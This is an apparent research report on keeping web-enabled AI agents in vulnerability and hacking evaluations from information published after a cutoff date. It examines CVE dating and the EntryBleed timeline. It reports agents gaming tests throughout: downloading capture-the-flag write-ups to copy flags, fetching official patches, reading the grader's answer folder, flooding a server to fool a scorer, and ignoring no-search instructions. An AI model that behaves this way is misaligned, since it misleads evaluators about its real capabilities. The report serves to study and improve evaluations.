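# Can AI agents with web search be kept from information about vulnerabilities published after a cutoff date?

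## What does it mean to test an agent as of an earlier date?

Testing an AI system "as of an earlier date" means picking a date and letting the system use only information that people could have found by then. AI developers and government institutes test how well AI systems can attack software, partly to judge how much damage a new system could do in the wrong hands. Many of these tests use real flaws that programmers found and fixed months or years earlier. For most of these flaws, the public web now has a description and the fix, and for some it also has a working attack. A system that can search the web during the test may copy this material, and its score then no longer shows what it could have done before anyone knew of the flaw.

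An AI agent is a language model running inside a program, called a harness, that lets the model act as well as write. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) explains that the usual harness gives the model a shell (a command line for running programs), tools for editing files and sometimes a web browser or search tool. The harness returns the result of each action to the model and stops when the model signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps. The shell matters as much as the search tool because the model can use it to download web pages if the shell has a network connection.

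### Vulnerabilities, patches and proofs of concept

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not permit. The CVE Program's *Terminology* describes the harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an attacker can read secret data, change data they should not, or disrupt a service. The programme runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and gives each entry, known as "a CVE", a number. For example, CVE-2024-4223 concerns Tutor LMS, an add-on for WordPress websites. Several of its functions did not check whether a visitor had permission to use them, so a stranger could add, change or delete data.

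A patch is the code change that removes the flaw, and it is often tiny. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities as test tasks, and the median patch for these changed seven lines in a single file. Anyone who compares the code before and after such a patch can see roughly where the flaw was.

A proof of concept is an input or program that shows that the flaw is real. In one CyberGym task, a function that reads a certain type of image file misread the program's memory if one section of the file was shorter than five bytes. The agent found the function in the source code, took a sample image that came with the project, and altered it until the program crashed. Causing a crash is still far from breaking in. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers the next stage with 898 tasks, also drawn from real vulnerabilities, in which the agent is given a demonstration of the flaw and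 must produce a working attack.

How much the evaluator tells the agent varies. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in two settings on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, all from CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets the application's address and a list of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, but no description of the flaw. In the one-day setting, it also gets the description from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government repository. Outside testing, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A zero-day test built on an old CVE only imitates this, because the flaw is already public and the evaluator leaves it out of the prompt.

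When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model long since surpassed, only the vulnerable code, it reproduced 3.5% of the target flaws. Adding a short text description raised the rate to about 9%, and a crash report and the patch raised it further. An agent that looks up the description during a zero-day test is therefore effectively taking a one-day test, and one that finds the patch has even more help.

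### Why evaluators use old flaws, and what it costs

Old vulnerabilities are useful for testing agents because they occurred in software that people use, which puzzles written for hacking competitions often resemble only loosely. An evaluator can rebuild the vulnerable version and test every agent on it. Grading can also be automated, because the right answer is known. Wang and colleagues run each proof of concept on the versions before and after the patch, and count it only if it crashes the first and not the second. This check can't be used for a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, because no patched version exists.

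Known answers also show that a task can be solved. Zhu and colleagues prepared a working attack for each of their 40 tasks, which took 5 to 24 hours of human work per task. They started from the published proof of concept where there was one, and otherwise from the description and the patch. An agent with a search tool can follow the same steps faster.

Wang and colleagues included a vulnerability only if its patch was at least three months old, so that the test would not endanger people still running the software. This sensible rule also guarantees that every vulnerability had a public fix before it was added to the test.

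Le and colleagues conclude that for any test built from historical bugs, the true fix is "at most one web query away". They tested agents on repairing flaws, but an agent asked to write an exploit could look up the answer in the same way. In one run, they left the agent's web tools on, which is the software's default, and gave it a bug in a data-compression package. After reading the bug description, the agent's first four actions were web fetches, and the fourth retrieved the official patch. The agent then submitted a repair that passed and cited the address it had copied from. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) says such an agent looks capable "when it is largely retrieving rather than reasoning".

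### The knowledge cutoff and the information cutoff

One remedy that seems easy is to use only flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists two cutoff dates, one for the end of the training data and one through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both are June 2026, and the model was released on 1 September. Anthropic also lists June 2026 for the later Claude Fable 5.2. A flaw that first became public in August 2026 should therefore be missing from what either model learned in training.

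The knowledge cutoff describes only the model, but an agent also has tools. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and lists web search and a shell among the supported tools. When those tools are on, the knowledge cutoff doesn't limit what the agent can read. A test therefore also needs an information cutoff, which is a date set by the evaluator. Nothing published after that date may inform the agent.

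In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model on text up to January. In March, the maintainers of an image library disclose a flaw and publish the patch. In December, an institute wants to know whether an agent built on the model could have found the flaw by itself, so it sets the information cutoff at the end of February. The model's training data contains nothing about the flaw, so a check of its training date would find no problem. But the agent searches the web in December, and a search for the library's name and "memory error" returns the advisory, the patch and nine months of commentary.

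The agent should have the web as it was in February, including the library's manual, reports of its older bugs, and general articles on how to attack image parsers. Removing web access would take these away too, and some evaluators have good reason to keep them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gives agents the open internet in some tests because a capable human attacker would have it. A faithful test as of February has to block what was published later and keep what was already there.

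The order of the dates can also go wrong the other way. If the company had trained the model up to June, it might have read the March advisory in training, and no control over the web in December could undo that. The test is sound only if disclosure, the first time that information identifying the flaw becomes public, falls after both cutoffs. (Disclosure can be hard to date, since a patch may appear well before the advisory does.)

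### Three routes for later information

Information from after the cutoff date can reach an agent through the model's memory, the network, or files left in the test environment, and each route needs a different remedy.

Evaluators have studied memory longer than any other route. Wang and colleagues tested for its effect by comparing each model's success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier vulnerabilities and 12.5% of the later ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference. This is mild reassurance at best, because the later groups held only 88 to 142 vulnerabilities, GPT-4.1 reproduced just eight in its group, and the test could easily have missed a real gap of a few points. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect memory to matter more. In their hypothetical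 example, a test from 2024 becomes considerably easier for an agent trained in 2026 because the model has absorbed the published fixes. This kind of comparison can't show what an agent would do with a search tool.

The network is the broadest route to later information, and a search engine is only one way to reach it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested agents on repairing ordinary software bugs and left the internet open so that they could install the components they needed. CAISI later found in the records that OpenAI's o3 model had also used this access to download newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix, and had read the repair there. The model needed only the shell to do this, not a search tool.

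Files in the test environment can reveal the fix even when the agent has no internet connection. Software projects keep a history of every change, and if the evaluator copies the whole history into the test environment, the official fix is usually a few entries after the vulnerable version. Evaluators also leave their own answer files where the agent can read them. In an early version of Le and colleagues' set-up, the agent could read the folder that held the official patch used for marking. On a bug in the programming language PHP, the agent's first six actions all accessed that folder, and its repair matched the official one word for word.

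### Contamination and tricking the grader

Solution contamination occurs when an agent, during a test, uses information about the answer that the test was meant to withhold. The agent can get this information through the network or from files. Training-data contamination occurs when the answer was in the text that the developer trained the model on. CAISI separates the two because ruling out training-data contamination does not rule out solution contamination, which can happen even if every task is newer than the model, as with the March flaw above.

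Researchers who study question-answering agents call leakage that comes through search "search-time contamination". *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades it by severity, from search results that only reveal which test a question belongs to, through pages that supply the passage behind the question, to pages that contain both the question and its answer. For a vulnerability test, the rough equivalents are a page about the test, an advisory, and a published exploit.

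An agent whose record contains an answer page might still have solved the task without it. To test whether success depends on such a page, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, ran the same questions with a planted source that gave the right answer and with an otherwise matching source that gave a wrong one. Across three models, success was 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the right answer planted, so the scores depended on the planted answer and not just on having one more document to read. The method would also work for hacking tests, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about them because the questions were general-knowledge puzzles built on Wikipedia and the models were small.

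A separate problem is what Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* calls grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the task. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular CVE to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program gave it credit because it checked only whether the server was down. The agent used no information from after the cutoff, so a perfect information cutoff would not have prevented this.

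Whether any of this counts as cheating depends on the definition. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word only for actions that are out of scope or that the rules forbid. CAISI's *Background* page applies it when the result defeats what the evaluator meant to measure, whatever the model understood or had been told. CAISI's definition is more useful for an information cutoff, because an agent with permission to search can come across the patch while reading about the library. That agent has broken no rule, but its score doesn't show what it could have done in February.

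Rules have a place in these tests, and evaluators write them into prompts. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reprints a prompt that forbids the agent from trying to access the fixed version of the program, because "It is secret." The fixed version is secret only within the test, since the projects in CyberGym are open source and anyone can download their fixed versions from the public web.

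Abdelnabi and colleagues call constraints on the agent's own conduct "inner protections" and constraints built into the environment "outer" ones. They think security tests rely far too heavily on the inner kind, since the skill being tested is getting around barriers. Their distinction separates two questions about an information cutoff. The first is whether an agent that can reach later material can refrain from using it. The second is whether, if the agent can't be relied on to refrain, someone else can keep the material out of its reach.

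## When does information about a vulnerability become public?

To keep an agent from seeing material published after a cutoff, an evaluator first has to decide which material that is. Information about a vulnerability comes out in pieces, often over months, and different people date the pieces for different purposes. The same page can be before the cutoff by one date and after it by another.

### From the mistake to the write-up

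A vulnerability begins when a programmer adds faulty code to a project. If the project is open source, anyone can read that code from that day on, but the flaw may go unnoticed for years. An agent in a zero-day test should have this code, because its task is to find the flaw.

Eventually a person or a fuzzer finds the flaw. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software enormous numbers of odd inputs and logs which ones make it crash. People usually report flaws to the maintainers privately, so that a fix can be ready before attackers learn of the problem, and normally nothing new is public at this stage. But some projects take bug reports publicly, and a report of a crash on very short image files would give an agent a good place to start.

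A maintainer then writes a fix and adds it to the project as a commit, a recorded change to the code with a short message. Uploading the commit makes the patch public, and some commits also show how to trigger the flaw. For example, *ExploitGym* includes flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Google keeps the crashing inputs from its fuzzers private, but the public fixes came with small tests for the same flaws. Running such a test on the old version triggers the flaw, so the benchmark's builders could recover proofs of concept without seeing Google's private files. An agent that finds the commit can do the same, even if no advisory (a notice that warns users about the flaw) exists yet.

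Maintainers don't always label a fix as a security fix. They may keep the commit message vague to give users time to update, or they may repair a crash without realising that an attacker could exploit it. The flaw may then get a CVE number months later, or never. An evaluator who searches a project's history for the word "security" will miss such fixes. However, if a test is built on an old flaw, the evaluator knows which lines the fix changed and can trace them to the commit, whatever its message says.

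Next the maintainers release a fixed version. The release notes may mention the flaw, and even if the source code is secret, people can compare the new compiled program with the old one.

A numbering authority, often a software company, can reserve a CVE number before or after the vulnerability is fixed, and publishes the record later. A reserved number reveals almost nothing because its public entry has no description yet. The published record usually has a short description, a list of affected products and some links. The links can matter more than the description because they may lead to the patch or to an exploit.

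Other organisations then add to the record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds details such as severity scores and product lists, which it calls "enrichment". NIST used to aim to enrich every CVE. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised CVEs that meet certain criteria. The others stay in the database without enrichment unless NIST finds time for them or grants a user's request. NIST might therefore add details to a 2025 record in 2027 or not at all.

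Exploits and detailed write-ups often come last, once users have had time to update. But a finder can publish an exploit on the first day, and some flaws never get a fix. Exploits and detailed write-ups are the most useful material to an agent because they show which approach works.

### What the date fields mean

Each database has its own dates, and so does git, the program that most software projects use to record changes to their code.

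| Date field | What it marks | Who sets it | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record, reserved | The numbering authority set the number aside | The CVE Program's system | Only through corrections |
| CVE record, published | The record appeared in the public list | The numbering authority, by publishing | Only through corrections |
| CVE record, updated | The latest edit to the record | The CVE Program's system | Yes, with each edit |
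| NVD, published | The record entered the NVD | NVD | Only through corrections |
| NVD, last modified | The latest edit of certain kinds | NVD | Yes, with each such edit |
| GitHub advisory, published | The advisory appeared on GitHub | GitHub | Only through corrections |
| GitHub advisory, updated | The latest edit to the advisory | GitHub | Yes, with each edit |
| Git commit, author date | The author wrote the change | The author's computer | Only if someone replaces the commit |
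| Git commit, committer date | Someone last applied the change | That person's computer | Only if someone replaces the commit |

None of these fields gives the date of disclosure. The "published" date in the NVD's *CVE API* is the day the record entered that database, which may be long after the first public discussion of the flaw. The CVE format has an optional field for the day the flaw became public, but numbering authorities can leave it empty. Some benchmarks, such as CVE-Bench, select flaws by the date of the record, but a flaw whose record appeared on 1 May 2024 may have had a public fix in April or earlier.

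Some dates in CVE records have changed even though they should stay fixed. In September 2024 the CVE Program corrected about 27,000 older records that had received wrong reserved, published or updated dates during a change of format. In February 2026 it edited a large number of records to "normalize" their dates. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, describe this as work on the format of the dates, so it probably changed few actual days. It still counted as a modification of each record, and the "updated" field alone doesn't distinguish it from a rewritten description.

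The dates on a git commit can be weeks earlier than its publication, because they record when someone wrote or applied the change. They also come from that person's computer and can be set to anything. Suppose the maintainers of the image library in the earlier example write their fix on 20 February, test it in private and upload it in March. The commit will still have the February date. An evaluator can safely use that date to choose a cutoff, because the cutoff will only be earlier than necessary. But if the evaluator lets the agent see all commits dated before the end of February, the agent will receive the patch.

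### One record in detail

CVE-2022-4543, nicknamed EntryBleed, is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel loads at a random place in memory each time the computer starts, so that attackers can't aim at a known address. Liu, Ravichandran and Yan (2023) calculate in *EntryBleed* that an attack that has to guess this address would work about once in 512 attempts. A second defence hides almost all of the kernel's addresses from ordinary programs, but leaves a small entry point visible so that programs can request services from the kernel. An attacker can locate this entry point by timing the processor's responses to guessed addresses, and the rest of the kernel's code lies at a fixed distance from it. The method takes about a second. It doesn't take over the computer by itself, but it makes other attacks much more reliable.

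William Liu first discussed the flaw with the Linux security team and a private mailing list for companies and groups that distribute Linux. On 16 December 2022, Liu wrote to a public security mailing list under the name Will. The post, *CVE-2022-4543* (Will, 2022), explained the cause, listed processors on which the attack worked, included demonstration code and reported that no fix was available. Red Hat, the Linux company that acted as numbering authority, had reserved the CVE number the same day, but the CVE Program's *CVE-2022-4543* (2023) gives 11 January 2023 as the publication date. The official list therefore had no description of the flaw for 26 days after working code became public.

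| Date | Event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Liu's public message | The cause, the method and working code |
| 11 January 2023 | Red Hat publishes the CVE record | A two-sentence description and two links |
| 29 October 2023 | Liu and colleagues present their paper | A full analysis, measurements and a proposed defence |
| 3 August 2024 | The CVE Program adds a block to the record | The same two links again |
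| 8 April 2025 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds to the record | A severity score and three labels for setting priorities |
| 17 June 2026 | NVD changes its copy | Probably product data and CISA's labels |

The August 2024 addition was part of a bulk update. The CVE Program (2024) announced that it would add a new block to its records over two weeks from 31 July, and the date in this record falls within that period. In April 2025, CISA added a severity score of 5.5 out of 10 and labels rating the technical impact as "partial" and exploitation as "none". OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-4543* (2023) gives the same date for the labels. The "none" is odd, because CISA's scheme has a separate value for flaws with a public proof of concept, and ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2022-4543* (2023) tags both of the record's links as exploits. An evaluator who relied on CISA's label to check for a public exploit would wrongly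 conclude that there was none.

The NVD's "last modified" date was also 8 April 2025 for a time, and INCIBE's *CVE-2022-4543* (2023), a copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still shows that date. OpenCVE now lists the NVD's date as 17 June 2026. The date probably changed because of a bulk update planned for that day, which would add product data and CISA's labels to about 95% of NVD records. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026) describes the plan, but this briefing is partly AI-generated and is weak evidence by itself. OSV's *CVE-2022-4543* (2023), the entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, has a different modification date, 10 April 2026, although its description still matches Red Hat's original.

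A search limited to records published before February 2023 would therefore return a page with material from 2025 and 2026. These additions would hardly help an agent, because the description has not changed since January 2023 and already named the method and linked to the code. A change to another record could be more harmful, such as a link to a new exploit added two years after publication. The publication date would stay the same, so the filter would still let the page through.

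Filtering by the date of the last modification avoids this problem but removes far too many records. It would remove EntryBleed's NVD record from any test with a cutoff before June 2026, even though the record's main text is from January 2023. If the June update did reach 95% of the records, the filter would remove almost the whole database. This happens because the field keeps only the latest date, so an NVD search for records modified in a given month leaves out every record modified since.

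Edits have also become more frequent. In November 2024, NIST announced on its *National Vulnerability Database* page that the NVD would start including additions from every organisation that contributes to CVE records, and it told users to expect more frequent changes.

It's better to rebuild the record as it stood on the cutoff date. The NVD provides a history of changes to each record, although it can be sparse for records from before 2015. Each contributor's block in a CVE record also has its own date. For EntryBleed, an evaluator can delete the blocks from 2024 and 2025 and keep Red Hat's, which has not changed since 11 January 2023. If Red Hat had later rewritten its block, the evaluator would need the older version from the history. Web pages rarely have such a history, and search engines often have to estimate when a page appeared.

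### Choosing a cutoff to fit the question

To test whether an agent could have discovered a flaw independently, an evaluator should set the information cutoff before the first public trace of it. That trace may be a bug report, a commit, a release or a mailing list message, and the evaluator has to look for it because the databases don't record it. For EntryBleed, the cutoff should be 15 December 2022 at the latest. An evaluator who trusted the CVE record and chose 10 January 2023 would let the agent read Liu's message and copy the code. According to OpenCVE, even Red Hat's tracker gives the public date as 19 December, which is three days late.

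Setting the cutoff a few weeks before the earliest known public trace of a vulnerability is sensible, since an earlier trace is easy to miss and a commit's date may be slightly wrong. This margin does little harm if the agent loses only a few weeks of general reading.

The ideas that lead to a flaw's discovery can become public before any trace of the flaw itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had noticed the visible entry point, including those whose paper the Linux defence is based on. Others had already attacked the same spot in Windows and macOS by different methods. An agent with a cutoff of 15 December should be able to read all of this, because Liu could. It should also see the mistakes of the time. Liu and colleagues report that as late as December 2022, Google's Project Zero, a respected team of security researchers, wrote that the defence stopped attacks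 of this type. Doubting that claim was part of discovering EntryBleed, but an agent that has read even one later sentence about EntryBleed already knows the claim is wrong.

A test of exploit-writing needs a later cutoff, after the advisory but before the first public exploit, because the agent is supposed to know about the flaw. The evaluator must also decide whether the agent may see the patch, which *ExploitGym* withholds by default. If the evaluator withholds the patch but allows web search, a cutoff after the advisory won't be enough to hide it, because the patch is often public by then.

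Another useful test, between these two, measures whether an agent can spot an unlabelled fix and work out the flaw from it, as attackers who watch public code can try to do. The cutoff for this test should come after the fix commit and before the advisory.

Some flaws have no date that suits a given test. EntryBleed can't be used to test whether agents detect unlabelled fixes, because there was no fix to detect. Debian's *CVE-2022-4543* lists none from the main Linux project, and one maintainer thought the project was in effect ignoring the flaw because it did not expect the defence that EntryBleed defeats to withstand attackers who already had access to the computer. EntryBleed also can't be used to test exploit-writing with a web cut off at a chosen date, because the first public message about it already contained the exploit. An evaluator could still give the agent Red Hat's two-sentence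 description, but would have to keep the agent away from both links below it.

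## Do agents look up published answers, and do instructions stop them?

Agents do look up published answers when they can reach the web. Telling them not to makes this less common but doesn't stop it. Some agents ignore the instruction, and even an agent that tries to follow it often has to read a page to find out that it was published after the cutoff date.

### What CAISI found in its old logs

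In November 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in the transcripts of its earlier agent tests. The transcripts record everything an agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. CAISI used a language model to flag apparent cheating, and people then checked each case in which the cheating seemed to have worked.

Some of the transcripts came from Cybench, a set of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges from past hacking competitions. In each challenge, competitors attack a system or study files to find a secret string, called the flag. Many competitors publish write-ups of their solutions. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a challenge and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. In one instance, GPT-5 downloaded write-ups through the shell, searched them for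 "HTB", which is part of the flag's format, and submitted the string it found.

CAISI also searched transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, the set of ordinary software bugs on which o3 had downloaded newer code. CAISI found that o3 used newer code to solve two of the 498 tasks, and found no other model that did so.

These counts are low, but they are weak evidence that lookups are rare. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, and the number of attempts at each Cybench challenge varied between models, so the counts can't be compared as rates. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) checked similar tools against human reviewers and found that the tools missed cases. The counts also leave out failed attempts, and CAISI says attempts to solve tasks in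 unintended ways were much more common than successes.

### Newer models with search tools

Studies from 2026 report much higher figures. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Each agent had a shell and tools for searching the web and downloading pages. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once, and 78 of the 210 successful runs (37%) involved cheating.

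Kouremetis and colleagues counted a web search as cheating if the agent was looking for a write-up, a published solution or the flag. They did not count reading documentation or researching a general technique. But they did count attempts to read the flag from files in the agent's own test environment, so the 37% includes more than web lookups.

Kouremetis and colleagues' figure of 37% is more than a hundred times the roughly 0.3% of logs that they attribute to CAISI, but the two aren't directly comparable. They counted more kinds of behaviour, measured the share among successful runs only, and made sure that no default instruction was already discouraging the agents. Newer models may well look things up more, but we can't tell from these two studies how much more.

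In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested an existing hacking agent with and without web search on 180 older competition challenges. The success rate was 12.59% without search and 24.07% with it. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other eight. For one challenge, it installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contained all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

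Lee and colleagues had designed this agent to start every challenge with a web search, so the 71 cases are weak evidence of how often an agent would choose to look. Some of the improvement may have come from legitimate reading. Still, a score that nearly doubles when search is switched on is hard to interpret without checking the logs. Search agents also look for published answers on general benchmarks, where *Glasseek* (2026) found one agent trying to reach benchmark material in 11.2% of its runs.

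### Fixing a flaw in xz

The run in which Le and colleagues left the web tools on shows how a lookup happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was asked to repair xz, a package written in the programming language Go that handles compressed files.

The flaw was in ReadUvarint, a function that reads whole numbers stored in a varying number of bytes. Each byte indicates whether another follows, so an attacker could supply data in which every byte indicates that another follows, and the function would keep reading.

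The agent's first four web fetches all related to ReadUvarint, and the last of them retrieved the official patch. Eleven turns later, the agent committed its own repair and reported that it followed the approach of a fix in Go's standard library.

The repair passed both of the tests that Le and colleagues describe for this case. One checked that the proof of concept no longer worked. The other, which the xz developers wrote for their own fix, is meant to catch repairs that only hide the symptom. The second kind is usually much harder to pass. When Le and colleagues ran the same model with a different harness in a separate experiment, it passed the first kind of test on 84.8% of bugs and the second on only 48.2%. Stricter grading doesn't expose copying, because a copy of the official patch will usually pass any test that the official patch passes.

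The agent was not necessarily being deceitful, since it named its source. A programmer given this bug at work would sensibly check whether someone had already fixed it. Le and colleagues similarly defend another agent that found a fix in the project's history, calling its search "a perfectly reasonable strategy". Lee and colleagues point out that human competitors also begin by searching for relevant techniques and similar cases.

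GPT-5's search for "HTB" is harder to defend, since a flag exists only to prove that someone has solved the challenge. Even so, the model may not have seen a rule against it. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an AISI finding that models, when asked, acknowledged less than half the time that their cheating was not allowed. The models may not have recognised the rule, or they may not have admitted to breaking it.

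Looking up published answers makes an agent's score misleading whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. If agents do it mainly because nobody has told them not to, a clear instruction should help a lot.

### Telling an agent not to search

If evaluators tell an agent "Do not search for the solution", they can read the transcript to see whether it searched. They can't directly check whether it followed an instruction like "Ignore anything you know from after this date", because that instruction is about how the model thinks.

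Kouremetis and colleagues tested instructions that forbade agents to search for the answer. The standard version told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to "search the internet for the flag or solution." The severe version warned that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions, and said that a correct flag obtained through them would count as a failure.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
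|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Successful runs | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Successful runs with cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Successful runs without cheating | 132 | 174 | 174 |

The standard column covers 21 models, because one model stopped without attempting most of the tasks.

The instructions worked to some extent. Models told not to cheat also solved more challenges honestly (last row), so without the instruction they must have been looking up some answers that they could have worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean successes with no instruction and 20 with the standard one. Deleting the runs with cheating therefore underestimates what a model can do. With no instruction, the overall success rate was 41.5% and the clean rate was 26.1%. The clean rate under the severe instruction, about 34%, is probably a better estimate than either.

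Even under the severe instruction, eight models had at least one successful run that involved cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards looking for the flag in the test environment, so an instruction that reduces one kind of lookup can leave another.

An instruction's effect on a single model is hard to predict. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 30.4% of tasks with no instruction, 69.6% with the standard one and none with the severe one. The standard instruction mentions places where a flag might be stored, such as configuration files, which may have led the model to look there. The increase could also be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once under each instruction. Claude Opus 4.8's clean successes fell from 20 to 14 under the severe instruction, perhaps by chance or because the warning made the model too cautious.

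Research agents in other fields have also ignored such instructions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found that agents retrieved the published conclusion "even when instructed not to", according to Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) in *BioStudyBench*, a set of biomedical research tasks.

An instruction not to search for the answer is also easier to follow in a hacking competition than in a test built on a real vulnerability. An agent that searches for a competition's name and "write-up" is clearly looking for the answer. An agent looking for flaws in the image library from the earlier example has good reason to search for "memory error", because older bug reports may suggest where to look, but that search also returns the patch.

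### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An evaluator might instead let the agent search freely and tell it to reason as if it were still February. Most research on such instructions tests models without search, by asking them to ignore facts they learned in training.

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models about events and set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before each one. They counted a leak whenever the model gave the actual outcome.

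| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.60% | 13.11% | 7.19% | 22.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.00% | 11.48% | 5.23% | 20.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.00% | 41.80% | 40.52% | 42.00% |

They also asked for longer, Wikipedia-style texts written as of an earlier date. A description of Twitter as of 2015, for example, should not mention that Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In these texts, between 13% and 17% of the three models' claims included information from after the cutoff.

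Telling the model to "use only information available before" a date worked better than telling it to "assume today is" that date, although both set the same limit. The instruction also worked better when it came before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the prompt influences the model's style of answer but doesn't make it check each fact against the date.

The figures for questions probably overstate the problem, because a model can give the right outcome by predicting it. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its knowledge cutoff. When a paper had found an effect, the model correctly predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. Outcomes are often easy to guess one day before an event, which may explain part of the high rates in the first column. But this doesn't explain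 Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate well, since that rate hardly falls when the event is a month away.

Ding and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge whether proposed answers to questions could have been known by a cutoff date, and explain its verdicts. They trained two smaller, older models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, to produce the same explanations and verdicts. When the smaller models later answered questions directly, their leakage rates fell from 76.75% to 0.75% and from 69.80% to 5.80%. In the longer texts, the share of late claims fell only from 21.82% to 14.04% and from 23.34% to 11.76%.

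This is a large improvement for questions, although a model can also keep that rate low by refusing to predict anything. At least one claim in nine was still too late in the longer texts, which are closer to the work of an agent that examines code for hours. The method also has limited use for testing offensive ability, because an evaluator usually wants to know what a particular model can do, and extra training would turn it into a different model.

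Li and colleagues say that "prompted cutoffs fail" and cite two earlier studies. One, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), tested whether a model would change its answer when told to use an earlier cutoff. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who was president in a given year, but only about 19.2% of the time when the model had to ignore the consequences of a later event. For example, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

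*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises Li and colleagues' other source, a study in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model to recall past economic and financial figures. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and telling it to respect a historical boundary didn't prevent this. That seems to conflict with the 82.5%, but the tasks differed. The direct questions about history offered two answers, one of which fitted the earlier date, so the model had an easy alternative to what it remembered.

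Such prompts do not always fail. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* also tested models that reason at length before answering. On the questions about consequences, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, far more often than the models without such reasoning. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved the results further with prompts based on recall, with the largest gains on questions of this type. But even with a 70% success rate, many runs in a test of offensive ability would be contaminated.

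Knowledge of a vulnerability is likely to affect an agent indirectly, as knowledge of the pandemic does in the Olympics question. An agent that knows about the March patch can easily avoid mentioning it, but will find it much harder to choose which of several hundred files to examine first as if it didn't know which one the maintainers had changed. If it opens the right file early, that may look like good judgement in the transcript.

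An instruction can also suppress too much. Lee and colleagues told their original agent, which had no search tool, not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". With two models, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts. They think much of the difference came from memorised solutions, but a model that takes the instruction literally might also hold back general security knowledge, which it was supposed to use.

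### A date limit that barely changed the score

*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that search the academic literature and write reports. Each task came from a published paper, and the researchers worried that later papers might distort the results, so they added a limit on publication dates to the prompt of OpenAI's research agent. Retrieval accuracy was 25.18% without the limit and 25.27% with it, and they concluded that later papers had a negligible effect.

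The result could mean that the agent had hardly used later papers in the first place, or that it kept using them despite the instruction. We can't tell which from the score, because it doesn't count later papers.

The average gives equal weight to two kinds of task. In the first, the agent had to find one particular paper, and it succeeded 50% of the time both with and without the date limit. In the second, which is based on review articles, the score is the number of papers found in both the agent's sources and the article's reference list, divided by the number of different papers in the two lists combined. This score rose from 0.36% to 0.53%, which accounts for the entire change in the average.

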